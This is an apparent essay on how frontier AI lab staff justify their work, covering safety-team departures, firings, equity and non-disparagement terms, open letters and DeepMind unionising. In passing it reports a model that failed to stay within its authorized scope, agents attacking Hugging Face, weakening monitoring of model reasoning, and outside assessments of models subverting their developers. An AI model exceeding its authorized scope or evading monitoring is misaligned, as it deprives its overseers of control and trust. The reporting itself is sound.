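In *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, Meyer (2024) described Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, as the latest in a series of long-serving safety researchers to leave. That August, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had estimated that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left. He also told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI. He admitted that he couldn't speak to everyone's reasons for leaving.

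If he was right about publishing, having safety researchers could still reassure other staff at OpenAI even as the public heard less about what those researchers feared.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, first relayed the Financial Times report about Preparedness without asking OpenAI for comment, and later added the company's denial. OpenAI says that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now hold these responsibilities. It remains unclear whether enough of a single team is left to judge a model's risks as a whole.

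Jain had taken over safety systems weeks earlier, when Johannes Heidecke left. OpenAI put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a research leader, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). One advantage is that safety researchers who work alongside the people training a model can influence it while it is still easy to change. But a research leader wants research to move quickly and may find it harder to accept a finding that slows it down.

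OpenAI closed several of its safety teams and took the bad publicity. This fits poorly with the most cynical theory, that a company keeps safety teams only to make its staff and the public feel better, because such a company would leave the teams in place and ignore them. The Superalignment team fits the theory better while it existed, since OpenAI famously promised it computing power that it reportedly did not receive. The reorganizations may also have had little to do with safety, as fast-growing companies rearrange many of their departments.

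OpenAI's Mission Alignment team came closest to having the job of reassuring people. TechCrunch, quoted by Ftrain, described it as designed to communicate the company's mission "to the public and to its own employees". Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, the company's "chief futurist". Seven people could hardly have kept up morale across OpenAI, and the company evidently decided it could do without the team.

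The hypothesis also predicts that other employees' comfort should barely have changed as these teams came and went. Most OpenAI staff stayed after Superalignment closed, but they may have stayed for the pay, the research or a belief in the remaining safety work, so this doesn't show whether their comfort changed. Not all staff were comfortable by 2026, when 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition in favour of pacing.

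### Should worried people take safety jobs?

If safety teams comfort the people who build dangerous systems, people who fear those systems have a reason not to join one. 80,000 Hours has spent several years on the broader question of whether people who worry about AI should work at the labs, and its current answer is "it's complicated".

80,000 Hours recommends considering jobs that directly target catastrophic risks, such as alignment research, safety policy and protecting models from theft. It argues that these jobs can reduce the danger even if the company as a whole increases it. The great majority of jobs at a frontier lab mainly help the company succeed and speed up AI, including jobs in research, sales, communications and human resources. 80,000 Hours advises people to avoid those jobs unless they greatly trust the company's leadership. It also warns that some companies have suggested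 other roles to people who applied for safety jobs.

The advice has become more wary. In a forum post, 80000_Hours and Koehler (2024) explained that events of the previous year had made them more concerned about frontier companies. An earlier version of the guide, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, listed the chance to shape a lab's approach to governance and security as a main advantage of joining. The current version says that influencing a company's culture probably shouldn't be a big reason to join, and that financial and social incentives might make it harder to think objectively about the risks.

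80,000 Hours discloses its ties to the industry. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. She owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. These ties are a reason to check its reasoning, though the companies are unlikely to want recruits to hear its warnings about most lab jobs.

The guide judges a job mainly by what the person in it would produce and how much that would speed up AI. It doesn't consider whether a safety researcher's presence reassures colleagues. Including that effect would weaken the case for some safety jobs, though perhaps very little, since one more researcher on an existing team probably adds almost no reassurance. The effect would be larger for the first few people on a new team, or for a famous researcher whose name the company can mention to recruits.

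One critic of 80,000 Hours' job listings went further and argued that many safety roles are close to ceremonial. In established industries, he wrote, engineers make a machine safe by first deciding exactly what it is for, who will use it and where. Frontier labs try to build systems that anyone can use for anything, so, he argued, their safety staff can't catch up with the growth of the models. He would prefer the companies to leave such roles unfilled and openly admit that they are being reckless.

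Someone who disagreed with him replied that even a ceremonial role might be worth taking, because a person inside can learn what a lab is doing, keep a record of ignored warnings and be in place if the company's priorities change. The same person also predicted, contrary to the moral buffer hypothesis, that researchers who build more capable models would take the risks more seriously if they ate lunch every day with somebody who was worried. Both effects could occur in the same company, where one engineer may think about the danger after eating lunch with a worried colleague and another may stop thinking about it because they know a safety department exists.

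The critic replied that people can keep having those lunches indefinitely. He asked when safety staff would resist if they won't resist the present pace.

In another online debate, a safety researcher who defended working at labs made a more practical argument. He wrote that teams building new models hate it when a safety review delays a launch, but mind much less if safety researchers use 5% of the company's compute. A lab can therefore give safety researchers a lot while giving up little, and they can do good work with it. He didn't mind if the company got some credit for that work, and added that a lab interested only in publicity would do better to use AI to cure cancer in puppies. Somebody objected that this is an easy way for a company to protect its reputation, because safety work that delays nothing doesn't threaten its plans, and pointed to the compute that OpenAI promised its Superalignment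 team but never delivered. The researcher replied that both sides can gain from such a trade even if no launch is ever delayed. He thought breaking the promise had hurt OpenAI too, because the bad publicity far outweighed anything the company had gained by making it.

He explains how a safety team can be both useful and convenient for the company. His argument also implies that outsiders can learn more about a safety team's power from changes to a launch than from the size of its budget, because labs can give up some compute without losing time to rivals.

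### Has safety work changed what companies release?

Safety research has changed how released models behave. Fortune noted that methods for stopping models from writing malware or explaining how to make bioweapons came from researchers working on AGI safety. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, also began largely as a way to make AI do what people want. But it made chatbots much more useful and so, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges, arguably sped up the whole field. Companies have commercial reasons to adopt a safety method like that, so their adoption of it is weak evidence of how they act when safety and business conflict.

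OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests found that it didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope. This is the best evidence that safety work is more than ceremonial, because the delay followed a test result. Anthropic's decisions to hold back the first Claude and to delay its next training run show restraint by its leaders, but they are weaker evidence of its safety teams' power, because Amodei says no incident prompted the training delay.

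OpenAI was under heavy public pressure when it made this decision, two months after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. An internal finding may have more influence at such a time than usual. If so, the safety team's power depends partly on outside scrutiny.

David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's preparedness framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier models before quitting in October 2026. In an essay described in The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he wrote that the company was rushing from one launch to the next without taking the care he thought necessary. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Both statements can be true, because a company can stop in an emergency and still routinely give its safety staff too little time.

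The public record also leaves out most of what safety teams do. The news rarely covers a researcher persuading a product manager to add a safeguard before launch, or a manager ignoring a researcher's warning, so outsiders can't tell which happens more often.

When a safety team raises no objection, other staff may take its silence as approval, but the safety researchers may be staying silent out of fear. That possibility became harder to dismiss at the start of October 2026, when OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak said his managers had objected to how he communicated with METR, the nonprofit investigating the Hugging Face attack, although talking to METR was part of his job. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he believed he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the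 ability to monitor its models' reasoning.

OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, and denied that it had fired them for raising safety concerns. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* pointed out that the remaining staff can't easily check the denial, because a company that had retaliated would also have reason to deny it. Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, said that safety work depends on the freedom to disagree and to consult outside experts without fear. It also said that OpenAI had offered this freedom until that week, which is to the company's credit.

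Their letter doesn't establish why OpenAI fired them. But if former colleagues did become afraid to speak, as they write, the company could keep all its remaining safety researchers and still learn less from them. An engineer elsewhere in the company who heard no complaints would then feel reassured only because colleagues were afraid to complain.

Outside evaluators could make that reassurance easier to check. On November 16, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organizations would work inside the company. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

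The fourth, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether training gave models a reason to subvert their developers' intentions, whether tough tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it inside the company, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. thezvi explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

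These reports will give other OpenAI staff something better to rely on than the existence of a safety department. They may also show whether evidence changes how comfortable staff feel about their work. The moral buffer hypothesis predicts that if Apollo finds it can't support one of the company's safety claims, engineers who read the report will feel just as comfortable as before.

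## How are these justifications shared and kept up inside the companies?

An engineer who reads a worrying report about her company's models will probably talk it over with colleagues before deciding what to think. Through conversations like this, a justification that many employees happen to share can become collective, meaning that they hold it partly because of one another. Newcomers then learn it from colleagues, everyone knows that the others accept it, and rejecting it has social consequences.

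The difference affects how much an employee should infer from her colleagues' agreement. Suppose she is 50% confident that her company does more good than harm, and ten colleagues tell her it does. If each of them judged independently and had a 60% chance of being right, each opinion multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Ten of them raise the odds to about 58 to 1, so she should be 98% confident. But if all ten took their view from one leader who is right 60% of the time, they count as a single opinion, and she should be only 60% confident. If the company hires only people who already hold this view, their agreement is no evidence, and she should stay at 50%.

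### Hiring, talks and friendships

Few outsiders have watched these companies at work for long. For the New York Times article *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI* (2023), Kevin Roose spent several weeks inside Anthropic, which then had 160 employees, interviewing executives and engineers and sitting in on product meetings. Karen Hao spent three days at OpenAI's office for *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (2020). For her later book, *Empire of AI*, she interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI executives and employees, but had little direct access to the company, according to The Nation (2025). Many of the book's scenes therefore rely on the accounts of people who were present.

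Roose found that many of Anthropic's early hires were effective altruists, members of a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Effective altruists were among the first people to worry about extinction from AI, so these employees had much of their justification before they arrived. Some staff used the movement's jargon or wore clothing from its conferences at the office, though Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, rejected the effective altruist label.

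Jared Kaplan told Roose that many people joined Anthropic sceptical of long-term dangers and became worried when they saw how fast the models were improving. They had real evidence, but they also worked among worried colleagues, and Kaplan's account doesn't separate the two influences.

OpenAI tied employees' pay to how well they adhered to its Charter, and Greg Brockman recited the document "like scripture", according to Hao's reporting, quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI's flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020). Hao later told TechCrunch that some people she interviewed believed in AGI so fervently that their voices shook.

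At Anthropic, Amodei does much of the work of sharing and maintaining these justifications himself. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he spent perhaps a third of his time or more on the company's culture. About every two weeks he speaks to the whole staff from a three- or four-page document, in a session that employees call a "Dario Vision Quest". He also writes a good deal on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, where employees can argue with him. Thousands of people hear the same reasoning from him in the talks, so when two of them later agree, it may only be because they both heard it from him.

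Friendships both reinforce and threaten the shared view. Lab staff often live with, date and go to parties with people in the same field, so someone who decides that the work is wrong may lose friends or a partner as well as a job. But these circles also include some of the labs' harshest critics, so frontier labs are less closed than the prison staffrooms and strip clubs that researchers on dirty work have studied.

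### When extinction becomes small talk

One Anthropic employee told Roose over lunch that there was a 20% chance of a rogue AI destroying humanity within the next decade. At Bay Area gatherings, people who worry about AI commonly start conversations by asking "What's your p(doom)?", where p(doom) means the probability of catastrophe. Hao reported that OpenAI's employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive and mostly saw the vote as a fun way to bond.

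In 2023, Ilya Sutskever told his team that they would "definitely" build a bunker before releasing AGI and that going into it would be optional, according to an extract from Hao's book quoted by Fortune (2025). At two company retreats, he burned a wooden figure representing a deceitful superintelligence.

In most industries, a 20% chance of killing everyone would be enough to rule a project out. Over ten years, a 20% chance is equivalent to a constant risk of about 2.2% a year. American nuclear regulators aim to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 a year, which is about 220 times lower, and core damage doesn't necessarily kill anyone. Staff would be recalibrating if they compared the 20% with a colleague's estimate of 50% instead of with the reactor standard.

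Roose's article contains a small example of this. He joked that a 20% chance of imminent doom also meant an 80% chance of no imminent doom, and by the end of his weeks-long visit he found Anthropic's anxiety reassuring, though he had no shares in the company.

But talking about probabilities can also keep people honest about the danger. A vague remark that "there are risks" is easier to live with than a number, because nobody can ask whether it is too high. Another Anthropic employee told Roose that he regularly had trouble falling asleep because he worried about AI. If Kaplan is right that people became more worried after joining, getting used to the danger didn't make it seem smaller to them.

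Their estimates of the danger and the level of danger they would accept may both have risen. A company could check this by asking its staff for both numbers every year. In OpenAI's vote, as Hao described it, staff estimated only when AGI would come.

### Cures, craft and "technically sweet" problems

Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, is the fullest account by a lab leader of what the work is for. He imagined AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, which he called "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He acknowledged that experiments take time, data may be missing, and laws and habits slow the use of new inventions, but he still thought such AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. It might prevent or cure nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminate most cancers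 and double the human lifespan. He also discussed mental illness, poverty, democracy and the meaning of work, with less confidence about the last two.

This can work as refocusing, by shifting an engineer's attention from extinction to cancer. Amodei anticipated something like this complaint. He wrote that he had mostly avoided discussing AI's benefits because he didn't want AI companies to sound like propagandists, and he repeated that the risks were serious.

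Another reason he usually concentrated on risk, he argued, was that market forces would probably deliver many of AI's benefits anyway, while people's choices could greatly change the risks. If so, the prospect of cures is a reason to be glad that somebody builds powerful AI, but not much of a reason for Anthropic in particular to build it.

Cures could still justify building AI quickly, because people die while they wait. About 60 million people die each year. On the very generous assumption that AI would prevent all these deaths, a year's delay would lose 60 million lives. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so the delay would save as many lives on average as it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.75 percentage points. On these numbers, someone who cites cures as a reason for speed must also believe that an extra year would lower the risk by less than this small amount.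 This counts only people alive today, and including future generations would strengthen the case for delay.

Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, a much shorter essay from September 2024, comes closer to pure refocusing. He predicted that fixing the climate and establishing a space colony would one day be commonplace, and wrote that superintelligence might be only "a few thousand days" away. He acknowledged that there would be downsides, but the example he gave was disruption to jobs, although he had signed the statement on extinction the year before. Others at OpenAI talk about both the benefits and the risks. In a February 2026 recording on OpenAI's forum, its chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, said that the opportunity was enormous but the risks were "quite substantial, too", and that noticing those risks had drawn him into safety research.

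Technical work can absorb employees' attention without any essay to justify it. Roose saw engineers finishing Claude's new interface and discussing what to do if too many users arrived on launch day. Problems like these can be solved within days. Geoffrey Hinton told the New York Times in 2023 that when people used to ask how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he would paraphrase Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, as saying that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it. By the time of the interview, Hinton no longer gave that answer.

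A history of the atomic bomb was popular reading at Anthropic, and some staff compared themselves to Oppenheimer when they talked to Roose about the moral choices they faced. The comparison is grim, but it also implies that they are important people at a turning point in history.

Anthropic's staff speak frankly about the danger of AI but have not stopped building it. Sam Bowman, a safety researcher, told Matteo Wong of the Atlantic in a company conference room that things were moving "uncomfortably fast", as Wong reported in *Anthropic Is at War With Itself* in January 2026.

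### Shares

OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to projections for investors that Quartz described. TechSpot reported that the company expected compensation to take up 46% of its revenue that year. For comparison, stock pay was 15% of revenue at Google before its stock market listing and 6% at Facebook. Pay at OpenAI probably differs enormously between a famous researcher and a recruiter.

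Companies usually hand over these shares gradually, a process called vesting, so anyone who resigns early gives up the part that hasn't vested. The shares are also worth more if the company grows. Coming to believe that the company should slow down could therefore cost an employee money, which gives her a reason to look hard for flaws in that belief.

The financial incentive has limits. Rivals pay very well too, so money does more to keep researchers in the industry than at a particular company, and it doesn't explain why someone prefers Anthropic's justification to OpenAI's. OpenAI stopped making new employees wait six months before their first shares vest, so leaving early costs them less. Some people also give up the money, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic before his shares had vested.

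### Terms for people who leave

OpenAI used to put vested shares at risk too. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company's exit agreement forbade former employees from criticizing it for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars. A forum post, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, traces the terms back to at least 2017 and adds that people who signed took on unlimited personal liability for any harm they later did to the company's finances or reputation.

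Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. In the statement, which Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces, he said he hadn't known about the provision, should have known, and was embarrassed by it. Vox then reported that his signature was on company documents that allowed OpenAI to take equity back. He may not have read the passage, but his signature shows that the terms went as high as the chief executive.

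On May 23, 2024, less than a week after the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity or enforce the ban on criticism. It also apologized and dropped the ban from its standard exit papers, according to NBC Bay Area's *OpenAI sends internal memo releasing former employees from controversial exit agreements*. The release did not cover mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticize the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore described it as freeing "a majority" of former staff.

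These terms make former employees' silence before May 2024 hard to interpret. Someone who said nothing may have had no complaints, or may have been protecting several million dollars. Staff who stayed had the same difficulty interpreting that silence, because the people best placed to challenge the company's account of itself couldn't do so openly once they had left and signed.

Other companies have also used non-disparagement terms. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in 2024 that the company had never tied a non-disparagement agreement to vested equity. He said it had included such agreements in its standard severance terms but was removing them, and that anyone who had signed one was free to say so. Anthropic said it regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could disclose them. A critic disputed this, saying that at least one agreement had plainly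 forbidden the employee to mention the clause. McCandlish also said that Anthropic would keep honouring its existing obligations, including those in mutual agreements.

In October 2026, two researchers who had resigned from Google DeepMind over the company's military work revealed that their British contracts banned them from criticizing it for life. Some current staff found the same clause in their own contracts. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, dozens discussed it on an internal messaging platform, and some posted an emoji reading "1984". Google told staff on October 30 that it would not enforce the clause against people who left. It later said new contracts would not restrict people after they leave, but it did not change existing ones. British law already voids any term that would stop a worker from making a protected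 disclosure, such as reporting a crime or a danger to health and safety. But an employee has to be confident that their warning qualifies, and a general argument that the company is building AI too fast might not.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) said that Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but that the company undermined it by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. Little is publicly known about xAI's terms.

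Anthropic and then OpenAI have also revised their policies for handling whistleblower complaints. The Information reported that both had nonetheless lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. But Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which includes such protections.

### "Doomers" and "accelerationists"

Frontier labs have critics on both sides, and a label for each group makes its objections easier to discount.

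People who think AI will probably cause a catastrophe are called "doomers", and people who want to build it as fast as possible are called "accelerationists". Some accelerationists call themselves "effective accelerationists" and have their own insults for people who urge caution, including "decels" and "basically terrorists".

In a 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, Amodei dismissed supposed proofs that powerful AI cannot be made safe as gobbledegook. He said that some people who cheer for acceleration had brains full of adrenaline and that he didn't get the sense they cared. He also said that being called a doomer made him very angry. He felt he understood the value of faster progress because his father had died of an illness that became far more treatable a few years later.

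An employee who hears the company criticized from both sides may conclude that it has the balance about right. This is a poor inference, because a company can be criticized from both sides and still be moving much too fast or much too slowly. Where the middle lies also depends on which critics people count.

Companies discount one another in the same way. Roose wrote that Anthropic's rivals most wanted to gossip about the company's ties to effective altruism. Someone who sees Anthropic's warnings as a movement's beliefs can ignore them without working out whether they are true.

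Amodei doesn't always respond like this. Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Roose that a developer who really believed language models could end humanity should stop building more advanced ones. When Roose put such criticisms to Amodei, he gave reasons and didn't question anyone's motives. He said that "the danger and the solution to the danger are coupled with each other", since a model that understands language better can also recognize more of its own harmful answers. He also argued that if everyone with a conscience refused to build AI, only people without one would build it. Roose thought this sounded too much like the claim that only a good guy with a gun can stop a bad guy with a gun.

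### How much dissent do the companies allow?

Few industries with a bad reputation speak as openly as AI companies about the harm they might do. In 1994 the heads of seven American tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The following year, the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson sued Jeffrey Wigand, its former head of research, after he spoke to a television programme. AI companies have let reporters in to hear their employees predict disaster, and hundreds of OpenAI's current staff signed the petition in favour of pacing. The contrast is large, though tobacco is an extreme case and nobody seems to have compared these industries systematically.

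Because of this openness, employees constantly hear objections to their justifications, often from close colleagues. This suggests that they don't keep those justifications only by avoiding objections. But hearing the objections may not change much. At a company whose mission is to prevent an AI disaster, an engineer who says that AI is terrifying is giving one of the company's reasons for existing. Dissent is more of a threat when an employee concludes that the company should stop, or takes a complaint to outsiders.

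The companies have been less tolerant of complaints that employees take outside the company. Google has a long record of conflicts with employees who raised ethical or scientific objections, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025). The same review found no publicly reported case of retaliation at OpenAI between the summer and November of 2025. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three researchers. One of them, Balesni, wrote that the company had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He denied sharing any of its intellectual property. OpenAI rejected the researchers' allegations but said it agreed with the recommendations in their letter, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

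Dozens of people at Google DeepMind criticized the lifetime ban where their colleagues could see it. The two current employees who described it to the Washington Post asked the newspaper not to name them because they feared retaliation from the company, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*.

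## What have employees' open letters challenged, and what have they accepted?

An employee who objects alone risks her job and is easy to ignore, so lab staff often object together. Since 2023 they have signed several prominent letters about how their companies are run, whom they sell to and how fast AI should advance. In the main letters, they never asked a company to stop building frontier AI. Staff have had the most success when they were ready to stop working, but they rarely have been.

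### Bringing Altman back

OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023. By Monday most of the staff had signed a letter telling the directors to resign and to reinstate Altman and Greg Brockman, who had quit in protest. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, who as a director had voted to remove Altman. The signatories complained that the board had given no evidence for its accusations. They wrote that they might leave for Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs, if the directors stayed. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

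According to the letter, the directors had told OpenAI's executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The staff cited this as a reason to distrust the board, but the remark follows from OpenAI's own justification. If the company exists to make AGI go well, closing it could sometimes serve that purpose better than carrying on. OpenAI had given a nonprofit board power over the company so that the board could make such a decision, and the staff sided with the company against the only body able to make it.

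The employees had respectable reasons. The board wouldn't explain itself, so they couldn't judge whether it had found something serious, and OpenAI's collapse would have scattered its safety researchers too. They also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion.

OpenAI employees' threat to leave for Microsoft helped make the replaceability claim true. If the directors had let OpenAI fail, largely the same engineers might well have built its next models at Microsoft.

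### "A Right to Warn"

Seven months later, a much smaller group argued that companies can't be trusted to oversee themselves. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), published on June 4, thirteen current and former employees asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- Companies would not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away vested shares or other earnings.
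- Staff and former staff could raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
- Companies would support open criticism, including in public, as long as it protected trade secrets.
- Companies would not retaliate against someone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, according to Time, and the other two had ties to Google DeepMind. Five still worked at one of the two companies, and all of them signed anonymously except Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The leading AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

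The signatories reasoned that companies know much more than outsiders about what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work, but have little duty to share this knowledge and strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers of AI weren't yet regulated. That left employees among the few people who could hold the companies to account.

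They also wrote that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were not enough. The quoted phrase fits both OpenAI's nonprofit board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI had announced another such structure a week earlier, a Safety and Security Committee that, VentureBeat noted, included many of the company's own directors.

But the signatories opened by saying they believed in AI's potential to bring unprecedented benefits, and they hoped that scientists, policymakers and the public could help reduce the risks adequately. They didn't ask anyone to slow down, and a company could have accepted all four principles without delaying its next model.

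OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It had already started to release former staff from its ban on criticism, and California later passed a law that protects some whistleblowers, but Google DeepMind's British contracts still contained a lifetime ban in 2026. The principle about confidential information is probably the hardest for a company to accept, because it would let an employee judge when the internal channels had failed.

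### Google's military customers

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and several resigned. Google responded by giving up the contract and promising not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Maven continued without Google. According to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, the American military has reportedly used it for targeting in the Iran war, as the replaceability claim would predict.

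In May 2024, about 200 people at Google DeepMind signed an internal letter asking their leaders to find out whether militaries and weapons makers were using DeepMind's technology through Google's cloud services, cut off any that were, and create a new body to prevent such use in future. They argued that military work conflicted with the company's mission and its published principles.

The employees didn't get what they asked for. Google removed its 2018 promise from its website in February 2025. A DeepMind developer told The National (*Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, 2026) that hundreds of employees had signed two petitions and that managers had ignored both. The developer said many people who had joined because they earnestly believed in using AI to better humanity now felt "quite betrayed". Staff also had reason to be careful about how they protested.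 In 2024, Google had fired 28 employees over demonstrations against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract it shared with Amazon to supply the Israeli government and military with cloud computing and AI.

The DeepMind staff accepted the mission and insisted that their employer follow it. They objected to some of Google's customers, and that objection would have applied equally to a much less capable model.

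### Why Google and OpenAI staff backed Anthropic

By early 2026, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over the same kind of limit. The Pentagon wanted the right to use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, even where the law might permit them. The Pentagon then told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic challenged that label in court.

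Before the negotiations ended, Google and OpenAI employees published an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". The signatories wanted their leaders to put aside their differences and keep refusing the same two uses, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures on February 27, and The Decoder reported that 175 of the early signatories were from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. By March 10, the letter had nearly 900 signatures (Fortune, 2026).

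In siding with a competitor, the signatories were mostly asking their own leaders to keep their word. Altman had said that week that OpenAI would also refuse to let its models control autonomous weapons. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, had spoken in support of Anthropic's position, and more than 100 of Google's AI staff wrote to him separately to ask for the same limits. The open letter's signatories also wrote that the government was "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in," as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, and they believed this could work only if nobody knew where the others stood.

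This disputes the claim that someone else will do it anyway. A company that believes its rivals will agree has a reason to agree too, so the belief can make the claim true.

Whether a letter can break this pattern depends on how much a company gains by being the only one to agree. Suppose there are two companies, and each values the outcome at 3 if both refuse the government's terms and at 1 if both agree. A company that refuses alone gets 0, since it loses the contract and the work happens anyway. Let p be the chance that the other company refuses. If agreeing alone is worth 2, refusing is the better choice when

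3p > 2p + (1 − p),

which means when p is above one half. A letter that shows each company how strongly the other's staff feel could push p past that point. But if agreeing alone is worth 4, the right side becomes 4p + (1 − p), which is always larger than 3p. Each company then does better by agreeing whatever it expects of the other, a situation known as the prisoner's dilemma, and knowing where everyone stands doesn't help.

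OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the collapse of Anthropic's talks. The Atlantic reported, according to Hvylya, that OpenAI had been negotiating while Altman was making his public statements. This looks more like the prisoner's dilemma, but Altman said the deal contained the same two limits, so he may not have thought he was giving in.

Google agreed in April to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", although more than 600 of its employees signed a letter against the deal. According to Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*, agreements like Google's reportedly rule out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but give the company no right to veto what the government does. Anthropic had wanted a prohibition, but the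 other companies accepted a condition of human oversight and let the government judge whether that condition was met.

The letter therefore failed at both companies, though staff from both later supported Anthropic in court. The signatories had objected to only two uses. They did not challenge the rest of the companies' military work or the race to build more capable models.

### From petitions to a union

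Google DeepMind's British staff then turned to unionising, a more forceful method. In April 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union at the company voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition. Only union members voted, so the result doesn't show what most employees think (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). In May, the union and a second one, Unite, wrote to management on behalf of about 1,000 staff.

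They wanted Google to stop supplying AI to the American and Israeli militaries, restore its 2018 promise and set up an independent ethics body. They also wanted each employee to have the right to refuse a project on moral grounds. Google declined to recognize the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service, according to tportal's *Pobuna u Googleovu AI carstvu*.

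The talks went badly, and on November 12 the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that can order a ballot (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026, citing WIRED). A union official complained that management had treated the matter as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides. By December 1, a vote of about 1,200 London staff was expected soon, and two organizers told Steinhorn they hoped more than half would take part (*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, 2026).

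Winning the vote might not give staff much say over contracts. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) points out that British law limits a union's influence to matters such as working conditions. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff had never had very direct influence, and that they got results by making a controversial project more trouble than it was worth. The organizers have discussed "research strikes", in which staff would stop doing work likely to improve Gemini.

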